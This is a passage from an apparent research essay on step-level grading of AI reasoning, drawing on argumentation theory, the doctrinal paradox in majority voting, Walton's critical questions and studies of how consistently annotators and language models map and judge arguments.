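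Yu and Zenker argue that this difficulty is general. The standard tests for telling linked from convergent arguments depend on how an argument's strength changes when someone revises a premise. Analysts therefore have to judge strength before they can identify the structure, although they were supposed to identify the structure first. In *The linked-convergent distinction*, Hitchcock (2015) suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given argument is linked or convergent. If so, a diagram can't be a neutral input to the scoring, since whoever draws it has already judged part of the argument's strength.

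### Reasons that change one another

Every rule so far assumes that a reason's strength stays the same when other reasons join it. The study of accrual, the way several reasons for one conclusion combine, casts doubt on this. In Prakken's example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but some runners find the two together less unpleasant than either alone. Similarly, if two acquaintances tend to back up each other's false stories, their joint testimony can be weaker evidence than the testimony of one alone. We can see this by comparing 100 cases where an event happened with 100 where it did not.

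| | Witness 1 reports it | Witness 2 reports it | Both report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened (100 cases) | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Event did not happen (100 cases) | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Chance that it happened, given the report | 62% | 62% | 33% |

Someone who knows only that witness 1 reported the event should think it probably happened, and the same is true for witness 2. But someone who knows that both witnesses reported it should think it probably did not happen. Treating the two reports as independent would instead give a 72% probability that it happened. Prakken concludes that the strengths of an accrual's elements do not, in general, determine its strength. A formula that uses only step scores will therefore sometimes be wrong, even if every score is accurate.

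Accrual can also let reasons that fail individually succeed together. Suppose that neither rain nor a hangover is enough to keep a runner at home after three days without a run, but that both together are. Each loses when weighed alone against the reason to run, so a rule that fails an argument whenever one of its parts fails would wrongly reject the combined case. Pollock found accrual a natural idea but denied that it exists. Verheij (1995), in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, replies that it does, and lets groups of arguments defeat other groups.

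Prakken's solution is to check each reason separately for flaws, drop any that fail, and then weigh all the remaining reasons on one side against all those on the other. In one of his examples, four witnesses support a claim and two deny it, but two of the supporting witnesses conferred beforehand and one of the denying witnesses has lied in earlier testimony. That leaves two witnesses against one, but the larger number does not automatically win, because someone still has to judge which side is stronger. For step-level supervision, this suggests asking graders to judge at each step whether a reason counts at all, and leaving whether it wins to a judgment of the whole argument. Prakken also cites the view that a statutory rule usually should not be combined with other reasons, because the legislature has often already weighed them in writing the rule.

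The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further with holism about reasons. On this view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may be a reason for the opposite. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humor may be no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the offense. A receptive audience enables the humor to count as a reason, and an overly somber mood can strengthen that reason. A grader who sees only "the remark would be funny, so there is a reason to make it" can't give that step a label that holds in every context.

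Atomists reply that the reason has not changed and that Dancy has described only part of it. They say the whole reason is that the remark is funny, inoffensive and welcome to its audience, and that this counts in favor wherever it occurs. A step grader could apply this reply by requiring each step to state its conditions. One worry is that a reason made of so many facts will seldom occur twice, leaving few training examples of any one reason. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons, and that some reasons do look constant. For example, the fact that an action causes suffering to a non-rational being always seems to count against the action.

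Holism, the view that the force of a reason depends on context, is less of a problem for step scoring than it first appears. Reasons may still vary with context in a regular way, and a reward model that reads the whole argument could learn the pattern. The problem would be much worse if no finite rule led from the reasons in a case to the right verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker thinks particularists like Dancy are committed to this view, and objects that it makes it hard to understand what "counting in favor" means. It would be just as hard to understand what a step score means.

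### When graders vote on each step

Combining labels across graders causes a different problem, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discovered in courts with several judges and named the doctrinal paradox. The standard example, from *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), is a lawsuit in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three graders might judge the case as follows.

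| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Grader 2 | yes | no | no |
| Grader 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each grader is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Suppose a model writes four answers to the question and a training pipeline labels each claim by majority vote.

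| Answer | Contract label | Breach label | Verdict label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract, breach, so liable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Valid contract, no breach, so not liable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No valid contract, conduct that would breach one, so not liable | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Valid contract, breach, so not liable | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only answer with full marks is the incoherent one, which no grader believes. Both the product and the minimum of the step scores would select it. In the answer that matches grader 1's view, the labels mark the final inference as the error, even though all three graders consider it valid. A reward model trained on many such cases would learn to favor conclusions that do not follow from their premises.

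How often this would happen is unclear. If three graders each decided both premises by coin toss, the paradox would arise in 6 of the 64 possible outcomes, about 9%. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, prove that as a panel grows, the probability of the paradox may or may not shrink toward zero, depending on how the members' opinions are distributed. They also note that a lack of data has limited research on how much the paradox matters in practice.

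A court or a training pipeline can restore consistency in two ways. The premise-based method derives the verdict from the majority votes on the contract and the breach, so the defendant is liable. The conclusion-based method counts only the votes on liability, so the defendant is not liable. In training, the conclusion-based method amounts to outcome supervision with the majority verdict as the answer key. Asking graders whether the last step follows from the earlier ones, instead of whether they believe it, is close to the premise-based method.

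Neither premise-based nor conclusion-based voting is always more accurate. Suppose each grader is independently right about each premise 70% of the time. If the defendant is liable, the premise-based verdict is right 61% of the time and the conclusion-based verdict 49%. If there was a valid contract but no breach, the premise-based verdict is right 83% of the time and the conclusion-based verdict 89%. Kornhauser and Sager report more generally that conclusion-based voting is at least as good at avoiding false positives, and premise-based voting at avoiding false negatives.

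The verdict can also depend on how confident voters are in each claim. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three policymakers who agree that radical emissions cuts are justified only if dangerous warming is coming and new technology will not prevent it. Someone who is 60% sure of each claim will vote yes on both, but if the claims are independent, the chance that both hold is only 36%. Taking such doubts into account turns a two-to-one vote against the cuts into a unanimous one, while votes on the separate claims still favor the cuts. In an earlier article, *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager recommend that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing matters such as whether the outcome or the rationale is more important. Step-level supervision is meant to improve the rationale, which is a reason to base the verdict on votes on the premises.

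A cleverer voting rule will not remove the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, prove this for any group of two or more people who judge at least two claims, their conjunction and its negation. No rule can meet all three of these conditions and always produce a complete, consistent set of group judgments that includes whatever follows from them:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
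- **Anonymity:** it gives no member's judgments special weight.
- **Systematicity:** it treats every claim in the same way.

A pipeline can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. Appointing a head grader gives up anonymity, voting only on premises gives up systematicity, and leaving some claims unlabelled gives up completeness. The theorem covers yes-or-no judgments, so a pipeline can instead keep the share of graders who accept each claim. In the contract case the shares are 2/3 for each premise and 1/3 for the conclusion, which are consistent as probabilities. The product rule would still go wrong, because it would multiply the premises' shares and get 0.44 instead of 1/3.

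### Agreeing on the result or on the reasons

The paradox is reversed when different reasons support the same conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager describe a community split into three equal groups over a proposal to ease restrictions on abortion. One group opposes it. Another supports it for reasons of gender equality but rejects the argument from autonomy, and the third supports it for reasons of autonomy but rejects the argument from equality. Two-thirds of the community accept the proposal, but two-thirds also reject each argument for it, so step labels set by majority vote would mark both arguments as wrong.

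The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers agreement of this kind a normal part of law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls it an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a result and a narrow explanation for it without sharing a deeper theory. For example, some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, others for ecological stability, and others because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Judges have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues whose basic values differ, so Sunstein thinks they do well to stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case. He relies on examples and does not measure how common such agreements are.

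If Sunstein is right, graders will often agree more readily on outcomes than on the arguments for them, which favors judging the outcome. Graders could still label some steps, because the agreements he has in mind usually include a low-level reason. For example, people with no shared theory of punishment can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense and that it applies to a particular driver. Labels would be much less reliable for a step that derived the speed limit from a theory of justice.

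Sunstein also describes the opposite pattern, in which people share a principle but disagree about cases. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or they favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators can agree that a regulation must provide "a margin of safety" and leave others to decide what that requires. In these cases an outcome label mostly records which side the grader is on, while step labels can show that the dispute begins where someone applies the principle. Sometimes people agree only on an intermediate rule. They may accept that government can restrict speech only when there is a clear and present danger, but disagree both about why and about whether the rule permits restricting a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan. Graders of such an argument might agree on the label for the step that states the rule but disagree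 on the labels for the steps that justify and apply it.

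## Argumentation schemes and critical questions as a way to grade steps

Graders who disagree about whether a step is good may still agree on what to ask about it. The philosopher Douglas Walton spent decades cataloguing such questions. An argumentation scheme is a named pattern of everyday inference, such as argument from analogy, and each scheme has critical questions about the ways it tends to fail. *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, describes about sixty schemes. Some rely on a source such as an expert or a witness, some apply a rule or precedent to a case, and others are general patterns of reasoning, such as choosing an action because it serves a goal.

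A grader using schemes would name the scheme behind a step, list the critical questions that apply, and count how many the reasoning answers, rather than having to decide outright whether the step is good.

### Argument from expert opinion

The usual test case has two premises and a hedged conclusion:

- **Premise:** E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A.
- **Premise:** E asserts that A is true.
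- **Conclusion:** A is plausibly true.

Suppose the ambulance hearing turns to whether the crew was answering an emergency, and a model writes: "Dr. Lind, a cardiologist for twenty years, testified that the caller's chest pain needed treatment within minutes, so the call was an emergency." Walton's six critical questions, which *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists by name, apply to this step as follows.

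| Question | Applied to this step | What the step offers |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Is Dr. Lind a credible expert? | Twenty years as a cardiologist |
| Field | Does the claim belong to cardiology? | It concerns chest pain |
| Opinion | What did Dr. Lind say that implies the claim? | The pain needed treatment within minutes |
| Trustworthiness | Is Dr. Lind personally reliable? | Nothing |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Nothing |
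| Backup evidence | What evidence supports the opinion? | Nothing |

Evidence that Dr. Lind is married to the driver would undercut the step, and testimony from three other cardiologists that the pain was harmless would rebut it. But the questions do not test the scheme itself. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* points out that every version of the scheme, however many questions it includes, assumes that an expert's judgment is evidence at all.

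### Scoring an unasked question

The step answers three of the six questions, so it scores 0.50 if all six count. But nobody at the hearing has questioned Dr. Lind's honesty, so it seems harsh to mark the step down for not addressing it.

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, shows how to evaluate arguments from expert opinion in three formal computer models. One of them, Carneades, divides the burden of proof between the arguer and the critic. The arguer must be ready to support the expert's credentials, field, statement and evidence. Carneades treats doubts about trustworthiness or consistency as exceptions, so the critic must support them before the arguer has to answer. A step's score therefore depends on which critical questions the arguer has to answer.

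| Rule | Questions due | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every question counts | 6 | 0.50 |
| Exceptions count only when someone gives a reason for doubt | 4 | 0.75 |
| The same rule, after the city shows that Dr. Lind is married to the driver | 5 | 0.60 |

In a courtroom, the opposing lawyer looks for the marriage certificate. A model writing alone has no opponent, so under the Carneades rule the grader has to search the case file for reasons to doubt, and the score depends partly on how thoroughly the grader searched. Counting every critical question avoids this problem but encourages padding, because a model could earn the mark by adding "nothing suggests that Dr. Lind is biased" to every step that cites an expert.

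Law sometimes settles in advance who has the burden of proof. American courts screen expert testimony before admitting it, and the side that offers the expert has to satisfy the judge. David Godden and Walton argue in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence* (2006) that the courts' admissibility criteria are best understood as a set of critical questions. A grader could therefore apply the courts' criteria and burden of proof to a step that relies on expert testimony. Most policy and ethical arguments have no comparable rule for a grader to use.

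Under either rule, a step can get credit for unsatisfactory answers. Suppose the model adds that Dr. Lind is married to the driver, that other cardiologists disagree, and that Dr. Lind never heard the recording of the call. The step now answers all six questions and scores 1.00, but it is worthless as evidence of an emergency. A grader could count only satisfactory answers, but deciding which ones are satisfactory requires much of the judgment that the scheme was supposed to replace.

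### Scheme fit in TRACE

TRACE, the format for recording AI agents' reasoning from Chang and Chang, turns this approach into a formula:

$$\text{SchemeFit} = \text{SchemeF1} \times \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{questions that apply}}$$

SchemeF1 measures how well the schemes a grader names match human annotators' labels. It falls when the grader misses a scheme or adds a wrong one. Every applicable critical question counts, even if no one has raised it.

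The paper's policy example is an argument that music students get higher math scores, so schools should pay for music lessons to improve math results. It contains two schemes, one from correlation to cause and one from cause to recommendation. The questions for the causal step are whether something else, such as family income, explains both the lessons and the scores, and whether schools steer stronger math students into music. The questions for the recommendation are about side effects and alternatives such as math tutoring. The argument's SchemeFit is 0 because it includes no answers to any of these questions.

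Now suppose someone rewrites the argument to answer half of the applicable questions. A grader who identifies both schemes gives it 0.50. A grader who identifies only the causal scheme has a SchemeF1 of 0.67 and gives it 0.33. The formula mixes the grader's skill with the argument's thoroughness, so a low score may reflect a fault in either. For training, it would be better to keep SchemeF1 separate from the share of questions answered.

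Chang and Chang do not rely on SchemeFit for a verdict. In the music example, they provisionally accept the correlation, defer judgment on the causal claim until someone runs a suitable study, and reject the recommendation as stated. When a critical question has a formal counterpart, such as a statistical test for confounding, they go by the formal test. They acknowledge that most schemes have few such counterparts, so the answers to the critical questions have to serve as the verdict. They also write that their scores measure compliance with a declared policy and that there is no objective number for reasoning quality.

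### Whether people name the same scheme

Grading this way depends on graders recognizing the scheme, because if they pick the wrong one, they will ask the wrong critical questions. The best evidence that they can recognize schemes comes from *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020), which used the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Earlier annotators had marked 505 inferences in the debate. Two annotators trained in argument analysis each classified 55% of these into Walton's sixty schemes, using a decision tree of yes-or-no questions. On the about 52 inferences that both classified, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.723.

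That is a good result for a choice among sixty labels. Two annotators assigning labels at random, in proportion to how often each scheme appeared in the debate, would have agreed about 7% of the time. A kappa of 0.723 therefore corresponds to raw agreement of about 74%, so the annotators labeled roughly one inference in four differently. The sample is also small, and a rough 95% range for the kappa is 0.60 to 0.85. Walton was one of the paper's authors, as was Jean Wagemans, who devised the rival typology that the paper also tested.

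Wagemans' Periodic Table of Arguments replaces the long list of schemes with three smaller decisions. One is whether each statement expresses a fact, a value or a policy, and the other two concern the grammatical form of the argument. Agreement (kappa) was 0.778, 0.851 and 0.658 on the separate decisions and 0.689 on the combined classification. With the table, 17% of the inferences were left unclassified, compared with 3% with Walton's schemes.

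The paper names one pair of Walton's schemes that the annotators confused, practical reasoning and argument from values. Clinton had said she would pay for her proposals by taxing the wealthy, because it was time they paid their fair share. One annotator read this as a means to a goal and the other as an appeal to a value. The first reading calls for questions about whether the tax would work and what else it would do, and the second for questions about fairness. The 2008 book has a hybrid scheme for such cases, value-based practical reasoning, but the annotation guidelines left it out because it is a subtype.

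Other studies have found less agreement. Visser and colleagues report that Lindahl and colleagues got low agreement on Swedish newspaper editorials. Musi and colleagues used a different theory of schemes and got a kappa of only 0.1 from annotators with minimal training, which rose to 0.307 after more training and better guidelines. Song and colleagues cut the list to three broad schemes, and their kappas still ranged from 0.364 to 0.848. Hans Hansen and Walton had six coders, two of them experts in argumentation theory, sort 256 arguments from a Canadian provincial election into fourteen schemes or "none of the above". The coders found some arguments hard to classify because key terms in the schemes were open to interpretation.

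Trained annotators with a good decision procedure can therefore name schemes fairly reliably, at least in a political debate. Whether they can do the same for legal reasoning is unknown. In the Clinton–Trump debate, argument from expert opinion appeared three times and argument from rules once, which is too few to show whether people recognize either scheme consistently.

### How well models ask the questions

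*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) introduces a test of whether models can ask good critical questions. The dataset contains 220 passages of real debate and nearly 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers marked each question as useful (its answer could challenge an argument in the passage), unhelpful or invalid, and had to give a reason for marking a question unhelpful or invalid. After three rounds of revising the guidelines, agreement between two annotators reached a kappa of 0.54.

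None of the eleven models tested averaged more than 57% useful questions. The real figures are probably higher, because the automatic scoring treated any question unlike the reference questions as not useful. Thirteen teams entered a competition on the same data, and *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (2025) gives the top score as 67.6%. Three of the four best teams gave their systems information about which schemes each passage contained.

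The winning team (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*) tested how much that information helps. One model wrote candidate questions and another chose the best three. With schemes in the prompt, 56.5% of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 57.7% without them. Pooling candidates from both prompts raised the figure to 62.4%. Schemes seem to work better as an extra source of questions than as a template.

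Models were much worse at recognizing a good question than at writing one, and a step grader needs to recognize good questions and answers. In a further test by Favero and colleagues, 55.9% of questions were useful when three candidates were chosen at random, and 59.3% were useful when the model judge chose them. A perfect judge would have reached 93.5%, so the model judge closed only about a tenth of the gap. Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked three models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. None reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels, and neither worked examples nor fine-tuning helped much. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

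### How well models answer them

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) ran the whole procedure on newer models. Nine models responded to 200 moral dilemmas chosen because they have no clearly right answer. A judge model named the main scheme in each argument and adapted its critical questions to the case, and the model under test then answered them. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion.

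About 18% of the defenses failed on at least one criterion, nearly always because the reasons were insufficient. Two of the nine models, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accounted for two-thirds of the failures. The judges agreed on whether a defense had failed in 89.6% of cases, but failures were rare, so many of those agreements could be due to chance. If each judge failed defenses at the overall rate, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.65. Llama and Sonnet each failed about half the time. The judges disagreed on roughly 30% of these two models' defenses, which gives a kappa of about 0.4 by the same calculation. A formatting problem explains some of the disagreement about Llama. Sonnet was also one of the judges, but it and GPT-5.4 failed Sonnet's defenses for insufficient reasons at about the same rate.

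The study also suggests that graders learn little from naming the scheme of an ethical argument. About 70% of the arguments were value-based practical reasoning, the hybrid that Visser and colleagues had left out, so most of them got the same list of critical questions. Only one judge named the schemes, so the study doesn't measure whether judges would agree on the names.

Hedging is another difficulty. Defenses that scored low for sufficiency or grounds used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often than the others. Some of this may have been evasive, but qualifying a claim is also the right response when a question exposes a real exception. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish the two.

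### Agreeing on the kind of step or on its quality

The main objection to grading by scheme is that it gets graders to agree on how to classify a step, while a training signal requires an evaluation of the step. Two graders can both recognize an argument from expert opinion and write down the same six critical questions, yet still disagree about whether a cardiologist's marriage to the driver discredits the testimony.

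Defenders can reply that the questions break the evaluation into parts, some of which are easy. Anyone can check whether Dr. Lind is a cardiologist or what the transcript says. If graders disagree about the rest, they at least know that they disagree about trustworthiness, which is more useful for training than two conflicting overall marks.

So far the evidence favors the objection. The kappa of 0.723 measures agreement on naming schemes, while the nearest human figure for a judgment of quality is the 0.54 for whether a question is useful. Raw agreement was probably about 75% in both cases, so the gap is smaller than it looks. However, usefulness is a property of the question, and a useful question may have an excellent answer. Models show a similar split. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argument tasks, found that open models were good at spotting personal attacks and identifying the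 warrant that links a premise to a conclusion, but weak at rating an argument's quality.

The reply also depends on smaller questions producing more agreement once a grader combines the answers. Wagemans' typology is an indirect test of this. Kappas were higher for two of its three small decisions than for Walton's sixty-way choice, but slightly lower for the combined label. Disagreements on the separate decisions add up in the combined label, and the same could happen with six critical questions about one expert.

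None of these studies tested the reply directly. To do so, researchers would need to ask lawyers or policy analysts to mark the same few hundred steps as sound or unsound, with half of the participants working through critical questions first. If the questions raised agreement on the final mark, schemes would be a way to grade steps. Until someone shows that, schemes are better suited to checking whether a model has dealt with the standard objections. Rewarding a model for the share of questions it answers will probably produce longer and more thorough arguments, but they may be no sounder.

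## Whether analysts divide an argument into the same steps

Before a grader can score a step, someone has to decide what the step is. The two annotators who agreed so well on naming schemes in the election-debate study didn't have to find the inferences, because other people had already marked all 505. Line breaks mark the steps in a mathematical solution, but an analyst has to identify the steps in an essay or a court opinion, and two competent analysts may identify different ones.

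### A map of a small policy argument

An argument map is a diagram with a box for each claim and arrows showing which claims support or attack which others. *Ranking the annotators* (Peldszus and Stede, 2013) maps a short argument about energy-saving light bulbs as follows.

| | Claim | Place in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bulbs contain toxic substances. | Supports 3 |
| 2 | One bulb can contain up to five milligrams of mercury. | Supports 1, as an example |
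| 3 | They should come off the market. | Main claim |
| 4 | Unless they are virtually unbreakable. | Attacks 3 |
| 5 | They are not. | Attacks 4 |

Even this map can be challenged for treating claim 4 as a rebuttal of claim 3. Peldszus (2017), in *Automatic recognition of argumentation structure in short monological texts*, suggests telling rebutting from undercutting attacks by removing the premise and seeing whether the attack still makes sense. If nobody has mentioned toxins, it is odd to say that the bulbs should go unless they are unbreakable. By this test, claim 4 undercuts the step from claim 1 to claim 3. The main claim stands under either reading, because claim 5 defeats claim 4 in both.

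### Different maps of one paragraph

Other choices change which steps a grader has to score. Kirschner, Eckle-Kohler and Gurevych, in *Linking the Thoughts*, discuss a passage from an article on school grading. In short, it makes three claims:

- **a:** Grades have severe consequences for students' academic careers.
- **b:** Students with good grades can choose among many careers.
- **c:** So teachers' judgments must be accurate when they award qualifications.

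Kirschner and colleagues accept two readings of the passage, shown below as maps 1 and 2. Map 3 is also defensible, because the career options in b can serve as evidence for the consequences in a. The hidden premises are examples of what an analyst might add to complete each argument.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | a supports b, b supports c | a and b together support c | b supports a, a supports c |
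| Steps to score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden premise | Careers should go to the students who earned them. | Judgments with severe consequences must be accurate. | Wider career options are a severe consequence. |

Suppose a grader thinks a is poor support for b and scores that step 0.3, but scores the step to c 0.8. On map 1, the product is 0.24. Map 2 has no step from a to b, so the same grader may give the same passage 0.8, more than three times its score on map 1.

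### Three sources of latitude

Cacean's dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures* (2024), examines such differences in detail. Cacean calls them hermeneutical underdetermination, meaning that the rules for interpreting a text allow more than one result, so two analysts can disagree without either having made a mistake. Cacean traces this underdetermination to three sources.

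One source of disagreement is what a passage says, which Cacean calls node ambiguity. Analysts may disagree about whether a sentence is part of the argument at all, or about whether it is a main claim or a reason. Cacean's example is a sentence from a bioethics paper, which says that many people oppose research on germline gene editing "because it is unsafe". This could explain why people hold the view, or it could give a reason for a ban. The surrounding text resolves the ambiguity because it introduces a discussion of arguments against such research, but many texts don't provide such context.

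Analysts can also disagree about how finely to divide the text. One analyst may find two reasons where another finds a single compound reason, or they may agree on the reasons but group them into arguments differently. It can also be unclear whether a later sentence adds a reason or repeats an earlier one.

Finally, analysts can disagree about whether two claims are linked, whether the link is support or attack, and which claim it targets. Cacean thinks analysts can usually tell support from attack but find it harder to identify the target.

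### Why better coding rules do not remove it

When coders disagree, researchers normally make the instructions more precise and repeat the coding. Cacean argues that this cannot guarantee that coders will produce the same argument map, even with all the tools of argumentation theory.

Rewriting an argument as a valid deduction requires analysts to state its hidden premises, but several sets of premises will usually make the argument valid. Under the principle of charity, analysts choose the most plausible set, but their judgments of plausibility depend on what they already know and believe. Argumentation schemes have a similar problem. The lists of schemes are incomplete, some arguments fit more than one scheme, and there can be good reasons to reconstruct an argument without using a scheme. Theory gives analysts better grounds for choosing a map of an argument, but two analysts can still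 justify different maps.

A strict enough rule, such as counting every sentence as one step, can force analysts to agree. Cacean objects that the resulting data may no longer measure what the researcher wanted to know. This problem matters less in training, where an arbitrary division is acceptable if the scores still improve the model. But an arbitrary division can hide a weak step, as in map 2.

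Cacean argues from theory and worked examples, and acknowledges that the amount of latitude depends on the texts. In the dissertation's case study on affirmative action, careful reconstruction resolved some doubts about which claim an argument was aimed at. Coding rules can therefore reduce latitude in particular cases, but they can't be relied on to eliminate it.

### Treating a map as a random draw

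Cacean's remedy is to treat argument maps the way the theory of measurement error treats repeated measurements. A physicist who repeats a measurement gets slightly different readings, but can still detect a real difference between two objects by knowing how much the readings vary. Similarly, a map made by a coder chosen at random from everyone trained in the coding rules is one draw from the distribution of maps that trained coders would make. Two coders' maps no longer have to match, because a difference between two texts counts as real if it is larger than differences in interpretation would be likely to produce.

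For example, suppose three coders find 3, 4 and 5 reasons in one policy memo, and three others find 6, 7 and 8 in a second. If the memos did not really differ, all 20 ways to divide these six counts into two groups of three would be equally likely. Only one puts the three lowest counts on the first memo, so the probability of this result is 1/20, or 5%. With two coders per memo, the lowest possible probability would be 1/6. Cacean likewise warns that two coders, a common number in this kind of research, will often be too few.

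The same idea could apply to step scores. If 60% of trained coders would draw map 1 of the school-grades passage and 40% would draw map 2, the passage's expected score is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.46. A single coder would report either 0.24 or 0.8. If a rival answer scored 0.5 on one coder's map, it would not be clear which answer was better.

The main drawback is the amount of work required. Some texts have a clearer structure than others, so the spread of maps has to be estimated separately for each text. Many coders would therefore have to map every text, whereas in the usual method several coders check a sample and one codes the rest. The statistics are also computationally demanding, and Cacean leaves their application to realistic cases for later research. Language models could draw many maps with little human work, but repeated samples from one model measure only that model's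 variation, which may be much smaller than the variation among trained people.

### How closely mappers agree

Studies of annotator agreement differ in how much of the work the researchers did before annotation began. In the US2016 corpus, a collection of television debates and Reddit discussions from the 2016 presidential campaign, the annotators had to divide the text themselves.

| Material | Division into units | Annotators | Kappa |
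|---|---|---|---|
| Short constructed texts (Peldszus and Stede) | Fixed | 26 students with minimal training | 0.38 |
| The same texts (Peldszus) | Fixed | 6 more experienced students | 0.42 |
| The same texts (Peldszus) | Fixed | 3 experts | 0.83 |
| 24 scientific articles (Kirschner and colleagues) | One unit per sentence | 4, trained with guidelines and five practice documents | 0.43 |
| US2016 debates and discussions | Left to annotators | 4, with 50 hours of training | 0.61 |

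The tasks and scoring methods differ, so the kappas show only roughly which material was harder.

Peldszus and Stede removed most of the difficulty in advance by using 23 texts, each exactly five segments long, in which every segment was part of the argument. After a five-minute introduction and half an hour with the guidelines, students had to find the main claim, decide which side each segment represented, and say what it supported or attacked. Some of their disagreement was plainly error, since a few students nearly always chose the first segment as the main claim, even when later wording ruled it out. The six students best at finding the main claim reached a kappa of 0.69 on the whole task.

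The experts' agreement score of 0.83 shows that analysts who share a method can differ little on a clean text. However, two of the three experts had written the guidelines, and the texts left little room to disagree about how to divide them. The experts agreed perfectly on which side each segment belonged to but had trouble with Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting. When one expert labelled an opponent's attack as undercutting, another labelled it as rebutting about two-thirds of the time. Such attacks were rare, so this figure is based on few cases.

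In US2016, a disagreement about where a unit begins can also count as a disagreement about links. Scoring the two separately raised measured agreement from 0.61 to 0.75. Agreement was generally higher on Reddit than on the television debates, possibly because posts are short and the site shows which post each reply answers.

Kirschner and colleagues studied ordinary academic prose, and each article took an annotator about two hours. For sentences fairly close together, kappa was 0.53 on whether a link existed and 0.43 when annotators also had to agree on its type. Agreement on whether a link existed fell with distance, from 0.45 for neighboring sentences to 0.18 for those with more than two sentences between them. The pooled figure of 0.53 is higher than either because it includes many distant pairs that are obviously unlinked. The drop with distance is discouraging for court opinions, where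 a finding on one page may support a conclusion many pages later.

Much of the disagreement was about how many links to mark. One annotator averaged about 50 per article and another about 92, but most of the links in the sparser maps were also in the fuller ones. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that many passages can be mapped correctly in more than one way.

### When experts grade the same maps

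Two graders may disagree about how good the same argument diagram is. Pinkwart, Lynch and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Argument Diagrams in an Ill-defined Domain*, using diagrams by law students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students had diagrammed one side's oral argument in *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior Court*, a 1987 Supreme Court case about whether a California court could hear a claim against a Japanese company that had made one component of a faulty tire. The diagrams showed the legal rules the lawyer proposed, the hypothetical cases used to challenge them, and the facts.

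Two legal experts helped develop and agreed on the grading criteria, then independently graded 57 diagrams. They first sorted the diagrams by overall impression into equal groups of poor, medium and good, and split each group into better and worse. The two experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.71. After reshuffling the diagrams, the experts graded each one for coverage, correctness and the student's comprehension, and graded every proposed rule and hypothetical in it. They then gave each diagram an overall grade on a 12-point scale.

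Agreement on the final grades was 0.74, measured by a weighted kappa that counts a four-point gap sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. The researchers then looked separately at the middling diagrams, defined as those that at least one expert had graded from 4 to 8. Kappa was 0.10 on these diagrams and 0.83 on the rest.

One expert had used a six-point scale by mistake, so the researchers converted those grades before calculating these figures. They also raised the stricter expert's grades until the two averages matched. The 0.74 therefore does not reflect differences in strictness. Leaving them out is reasonable for ranking diagrams but not for deciding which ones pass.

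The result for middling diagrams matters because training depends on comparing similar answers. Best-of-N selection and GRPO both compare several attempts by one model at the same question, and these will often be close in quality. Once the model has stopped producing terrible answers, a grader who can only tell excellent answers from terrible ones is little help.

Some of the drop to 0.10 follows from the narrower range of grades. When two graders have the same average and spread, this kind of kappa is approximately

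$$\kappa \approx \frac{T}{T+E}$$

where $T$ is the variance in the diagrams' true quality and $E$ is the variance of each grader's errors. A kappa of 0.74 means that $T$ is about 2.8 times $E$. If quality is spread evenly over the 12 points, keeping only the five middle grades divides $T$ by about six. With errors of the same size, kappa falls to about 0.32. So the experts could have been just as careful with the middling diagrams and still have agreed much less.

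It is unclear whether anything else lowered the figure to 0.10. Pinkwart and colleagues think expert disagreement about law shows up most in debatable work. They may be right, but a sample of at most 57 diagrams is too small to reliably distinguish 0.10 from either zero or 0.32.

The explanation hardly matters for training, because a grader who compares similar answers always faces a narrow range. If grades follow a bell curve, a kappa of 0.74 means that two graders agree on which of two diagrams is better about 77% of the time. They agree 60% of the time at 0.32 and 53% at 0.10, compared with 50% by chance.

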